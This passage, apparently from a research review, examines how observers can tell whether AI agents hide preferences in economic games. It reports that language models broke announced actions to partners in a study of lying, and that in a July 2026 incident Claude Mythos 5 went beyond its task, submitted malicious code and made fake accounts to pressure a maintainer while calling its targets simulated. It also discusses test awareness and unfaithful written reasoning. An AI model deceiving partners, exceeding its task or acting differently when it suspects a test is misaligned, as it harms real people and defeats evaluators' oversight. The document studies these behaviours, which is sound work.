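The checks reduce the receiver's income when they misjudge an innocent partner. Some senders in the ultimatum game really were random, but strict settings flagged them as impostors. The receiver then refused every offer and lost income it could have had by accepting. Even against a deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. Alon and colleagues found no setting that worked best against every sender.

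If concealment is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one agent in a hundred hides its preferences, and a check catches 80 per cent of those agents while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. Only about 14 per cent of the flagged agents would be hiding their preferences.

An observer outside the game has no offers to refuse, so the equivalent of the defensive policy is to decline to report a guilt weight. The observer also has no earnings to check and must rely on the comparison of moves alone. A language model could easily fail that comparison for ordinary reasons, such as a preference for whichever option the prompt lists first. An alarm, like the earlier checks for a wrong model, therefore shows only that the observer's assumptions do not fit, which can happen without the agent concealing anything.

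An agent that hides its preferences may also raise no alarm. Alon and colleagues accept that a partner who understands the checks can adapt to them, but point out that adapting limits what the partner can gain. This limit protects an observer less when the observer studies an agent before its owner deploys it. In the ultimatum game, the sender has to exploit the receiver while the checks are running, but a trustee who plays fairly throughout a test gives up only payoffs from that test and could benefit later from the observer's good opinion.

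### Models that mislead each other

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether language models do what they tell other players they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action. These are the lowest and highest rates at which agents broke their announcements when all five ran the same model:

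| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 99% |

Lying depended heavily on the game, and a model that lied often did not necessarily choose the option that favoured itself. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's by 1.2. In more than 96 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 and Llama both ordered a different dish from the one they had announced. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, which earned each agent 2 a round, while Llama did the reverse, which earned each agent almost 3.

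When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned an average of 0.02 a round while they earned 2.62. Guilt gives a player no reason to order cheaply when it is already behind, so a high guilt weight doesn't explain Llama's orders here, though they might suggest one. Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its tendency to take the others' announcements as commitments, which is a belief about its partners rather than a preference for equity.

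An agent's honesty can also change while its choices stay the same. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, they ordered the expensive dish throughout. About 90 per cent of their announcements were false in the first round, but all were true by the fourth. Over the same period, the agents' average rating of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5.

This is strong evidence that language models mislead their partners, but not that they hide their preferences from an observer. The agents often described the deception they intended in plans that the researchers could read. The prompts also told them to maximise their own payout and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have encouraged them to make the two differ.

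### Knowing about a test is not the same as hiding

An incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, provides evidence that models recognise tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the task that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

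In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

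According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less, and they said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

Neither explanation has to involve concealment. A model that thinks its partner is simulated may see no reason to care about that partner's payoff. Its guilt weight would then differ between simulated and real partners, but it would be hiding neither value. Concealment requires the agent to have a preference that differs from the one it displays, to expect the observer's conclusion to affect something it cares about, and to choose its behaviour for that reason. Mythos 5 behaved badly while stating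 that its targets were simulated, which is the opposite of what an agent trying to make a good impression would do.

In a trust game, a researcher could test the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a model reacts to pretend stakes, the amount it returns should depend on whether the investor seems real. If it conceals a preference, the amount should depend on whether it expects the results to affect how people use it. This works only if the model believes what the researcher tells it, and a model that suspects a test may not believe it. UK AISI has also acknowledged that its sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when it is confident of success.

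Even without knowing the cause, an observer should report play separately for runs in which the model mentions a test. Suppose a trustee mentions a test in 80 per cent of runs, and splits evenly in all of those and in half of the others. The overall rate of even splits is 90 per cent, but the rate in real use could be closer to 50 per cent.

### What written reasoning can add

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can help distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well. A trustee who returns half in round three may write that an even split is fair, or that returning half will bring a larger investment in round four. In the study of lying, the private plans often showed in advance that the model would not do what it had announced. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama lied most, the plan already contained a different action from the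 announcement in more than 90 per cent of cases. For GPT-5.2 in another game, the figure was only 4.5 per cent.

A model produces its written reasoning in the same way as its other output, and that reasoning may not describe what caused the choice. Shi and colleagues therefore call their measure self-reported premeditation. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for treating its targets as simulated, which is a clear reason to be cautious about a model's written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

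An agent that wants to look fair has as much reason to write about fairness as to split evenly, so an observer should give such statements little weight. A written plan to keep everything in round ten is more informative, because neither a fair agent nor one pretending to be fair has much reason to write it.
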